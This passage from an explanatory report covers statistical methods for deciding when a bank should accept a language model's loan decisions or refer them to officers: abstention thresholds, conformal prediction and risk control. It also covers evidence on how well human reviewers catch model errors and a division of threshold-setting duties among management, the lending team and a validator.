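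*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a remedy in which the user lists the possible thresholds in advance and divides the 5% allowance by their number. For 12 errors in 571, the bound rises from 3.4% to about 3.8% if the bank lists three thresholds, and to about 4.4% if it lists 20. In their experiments, however, Dong and Shinnou tried every observed score as a threshold without dividing the allowance, so their proof does not fully cover their results.

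They tested seven small open models on multiple-choice questions, using disagreement among ten answers as the uncertainty score. They repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data, with a target of at most 5% errors among accepted answers. The table shows four of the models:

| Model | Errors if it answers everything | Answers accepted | Errors among accepted | Splits with no acceptable threshold |
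|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 4.4% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 4.1% | 0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 5.5% | 86 |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.0% | none | none | 100 |

The method cannot make a poor model useful, but it usually shows that the target is out of reach. In the Vicuna-13B row, the average error rate across the 14 splits where a threshold passed was above the 5% target, probably because a threshold could pass only when the sample was unusually favourable. The guarantee allows this because it counts a split with no threshold as a success. A bank that finds a passing threshold after several failed attempts should therefore be suspicious of it.

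### Conformal prediction without token probabilities

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set for a loan file contains only "approve", the bank can act on that answer, but if it contains both "approve" and "decline", the file goes to an officer.

The method needs some score for how badly an answer fits. Researchers had usually taken it from token probabilities, until Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, showed how to use repeated answers instead. A simple version for the bank, with a 90% target and the validator's 300 reviewed files, would work like this:

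1. The bank sends each file ten times and scores the right answer by how rarely it appears. If the right answer is "decline" and the model declines twice, the score is 0.8.
2. It sorts the 300 scores and takes the 271st smallest as the cutoff, because 301 × 0.9 is 270.9. Suppose the cutoff is 0.6.
3. For a new file, it keeps every answer with a score of 0.6 or less, which means every answer that appears at least four times in ten. An eight-to-two split gives one answer, while a six-to-four split gives both.

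If the new file comes from the same source as the 300, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 301 places in the order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 271. This holds however badly calibrated the model is.

A 95% target would fail at the bank because officers would receive all 1,000 files. On 6% of files, the model gives the same wrong answer all ten times, so the right answer never appears and gets the worst possible score. To cover 95% of cases, the cutoff would have to admit answers with that score, and every set would then contain both decisions.

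Another limit is that the 90% applies to all files, not just the single-answer ones that the bank acts on. A set with both answers always contains the right one, so it counts as a success. Suppose 60 of 1,000 files get both answers and the sets for 80 others miss the right answer. Coverage is 92%, but 80 of the 940 single-answer decisions, or 8.5%, are wrong.

Su and colleagues sampled about 30 answers per question. They calculated that estimating a model's probability for an answer to within one percentage point would take 9,604 samples, but conformal prediction needs only the order of the scores. Answers often had the same score, so they refined it with two more measures: how widely the answers to a question varied, and how close each answer was in meaning to the most common one.

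They tested open models as if the models were hosted. On trivia questions with a 20% error target, the sets for Llama-2-13B contained the right answer 80.1% of the time and averaged 2.19 answers, compared with 2.25 for the standard method using token probabilities. On web-search questions, the strictest target they report for this model allowed 35% errors, and their sets averaged 5.33 answers, compared with 4.54 for the best method using token probabilities. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that scores based on answer frequency generally beat those based on token probabilities across six datasets and four models. Losing access to token probabilities therefore seems a minor handicap for this method.

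Consistent mistakes are a larger problem. Across the four models that Arana and colleagues tested, all five answers agreed in 81% of cases, and 9.5% of those agreed answers were wrong, compared with 61.6% of the majority answers in the other cases. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to refer a case. But requiring all five answers to agree is already the strictest cutoff this signal allows, so no threshold could have brought the error rate among accepted answers down to 5% on those questions.

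### Guarantees on average

Conformal risk control extends the idea from coverage to other losses, such as the average number of missed debts. The standard version requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The error rate among the decisions the bank accepts can rise, because a stricter threshold may exclude right decisions as well as wrong ones.

An earlier method gave each decision a score. With a 3% error target, a wrong accepted decision adds 0.97 to the total and a right one subtracts 0.03, so the target is met if the expected total is zero or less. The method then chose the loosest threshold that appeared to meet the target on the reviewed cases, with a small safety margin. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which this rule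 exceeds its error target. The loosest passing threshold tends to fall just after a chance run of right decisions that future cases will not repeat.

One method starts from a strict threshold shown to be safe on separate data, then loosens it in a limited number of steps. It accepted more answers than the starting threshold did on three sets of questions, but could add few when that threshold had only a small margin of safety.

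The resulting guarantee averages over possible calibration samples as well as future cases. If half the banks using such a method got a threshold with 1% errors and half got one with 5%, the average would be 3% (assuming they accepted equally many files), which understates the error rate for the second half. The Clopper–Pearson bound is more useful to a single bank because it concerns the threshold that bank will actually use. Wang and colleagues also describe a method called Learn then Test, which uses statistical tests to control risk with high probability rather than on average.

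Neither type of guarantee covers each individual applicant. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains that coverage can be too high on easy questions and too low on hard ones, and that an exact guarantee for every case is impossible without strong assumptions. At the bank, the 600 most confident files include 60 from seasonal workers, and 12 of those 60 are wrong. If the checks work equally well for everyone, the error rate among accepted files averages 2.1%, but it is 1.4% for salaried employees and 9.3% for seasonal workers.

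All these methods also require future cases to resemble past ones. If seasonal workers' share of the files with the highest model confidence grew to 40%, the error rate among accepted decisions would rise to 4.3%, above the 3.4% bound. This is another reason to keep rereading a random sample of recent files. The bank could also set a separate threshold for seasonal workers once it has enough of their files to test one.

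### Whether people catch the errors

The cost calculation assumed that officers correct every wrong decision they receive. Experiments suggest that this is too generous, although the results vary widely.

Some of the worst results come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The AI was simulated, and a real system might make errors that are easier to notice.

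A study closer to lending had a better result. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt-collection files against a list of legal requirements. Half of the reviews came with recommendations from a language model that quoted the relevant lines of each file. With this help, students were right 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They caught most of the model's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

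Few of the files had serious defects, so the evidence on catching them is limited. In 18 reviews of files with inconsistent amounts, the share of students who noticed the problem rose from 61% to 94% with the model's help. In 19 reviews of files with a problem in the debtor's address, the share fell from 68% to 63%, a difference of one review.

The students had up to ten minutes per file, while the court's own attorneys average about four. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, but Worledge and colleagues found that six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. People can therefore miss errors even when no AI has misled them, especially when they are short of time.

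In medicine, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that 6.5% of a model's responses contained clinically significant invented details, and that supervising cardiologists identified most of them. By contrast, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without advice. It adds that showing the AI's reasons does not consistently help. The quotations in the debt-collection study may have worked better because students could check them against the file, which a reviewer cannot do with a persuasive reason.

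The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work. If an officer can confirm the model's decision with one click but must write a paragraph to overturn it, the bank should expect too few corrections.

People do not always defer to a model. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. It also finds that officials often override recommendations in practice. But these overrides can be wrong. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that, in uncertain loan cases, a lender may reject an applicant whom the model had rightly favoured, which can increase discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025) reports an experiment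 in which banking and personnel staff in Italy and Germany followed AI advice equally often whether or not the AI had been designed to be fair.

Imperfect review can change which policy is better. The table counts all the wrong decisions left in a month, both those the bank accepted from the model and those officers missed or introduced.

| Officers' performance on referred files | Errors left, 99% only | Errors left, 99% and 95% |
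|---|---|---|
| Correct every error, never overturn a right decision | 12 | 29 |
| Correct 70% of errors, never overturn a right decision | 38 | 50 |
| Correct 70% of errors, overturn 3% of right decisions | 49 | 53 |
| Correct 40% of errors, overturn 3% of right decisions | 75 | 74 |

In the last row, the stricter policy uses 135 more hours of officers' time and leaves one more error. The bank would do better to improve the review than to refer more files. It could have officers record their own income figure before they see the model's, show them the payslip lines next to each extracted figure, and limit how many files they handle in a day.

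The validator can measure officers' performance by slipping files with known wrong decisions into the referrals. If officers correct 28 of 40, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 83%. The validator should also include correct decisions, since an officer who overturns everything would catch every error.

### Who sets the thresholds

The lending team should not set the thresholds alone, because it benefits when the model settles more files. The validator should not set them either, since it would then be testing its own choice. The bank can divide the work among three parties:

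- Senior management decides the highest acceptable error rate, and what a wrong approval and a wrong decline cost, before anyone sees the test results.
- The lending team proposes a threshold, using files set aside for that purpose.
- The validator tests the proposal on fresh files that the team has not seen, and can block it if the upper bound exceeds management's limit.

If the proposal fails, the team can suggest a stricter threshold. To test it, the validator needs new files or must have divided the 5% allowance among several attempts from the start. Otherwise, repeated proposals would make the test less reliable, just as repeated versions of the instructions would.

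The same parties should agree in advance what happens when the evidence expires. After a provider's update, until the validator has retested the model, the bank could refer all files at 95% confidence and accept those at 99% only if they pass the checks and the model passes a quick run of the sentinel set. The lending team should also need the validator's agreement to lower a threshold when referrals pile up, because a backlog does not make the model more accurate.
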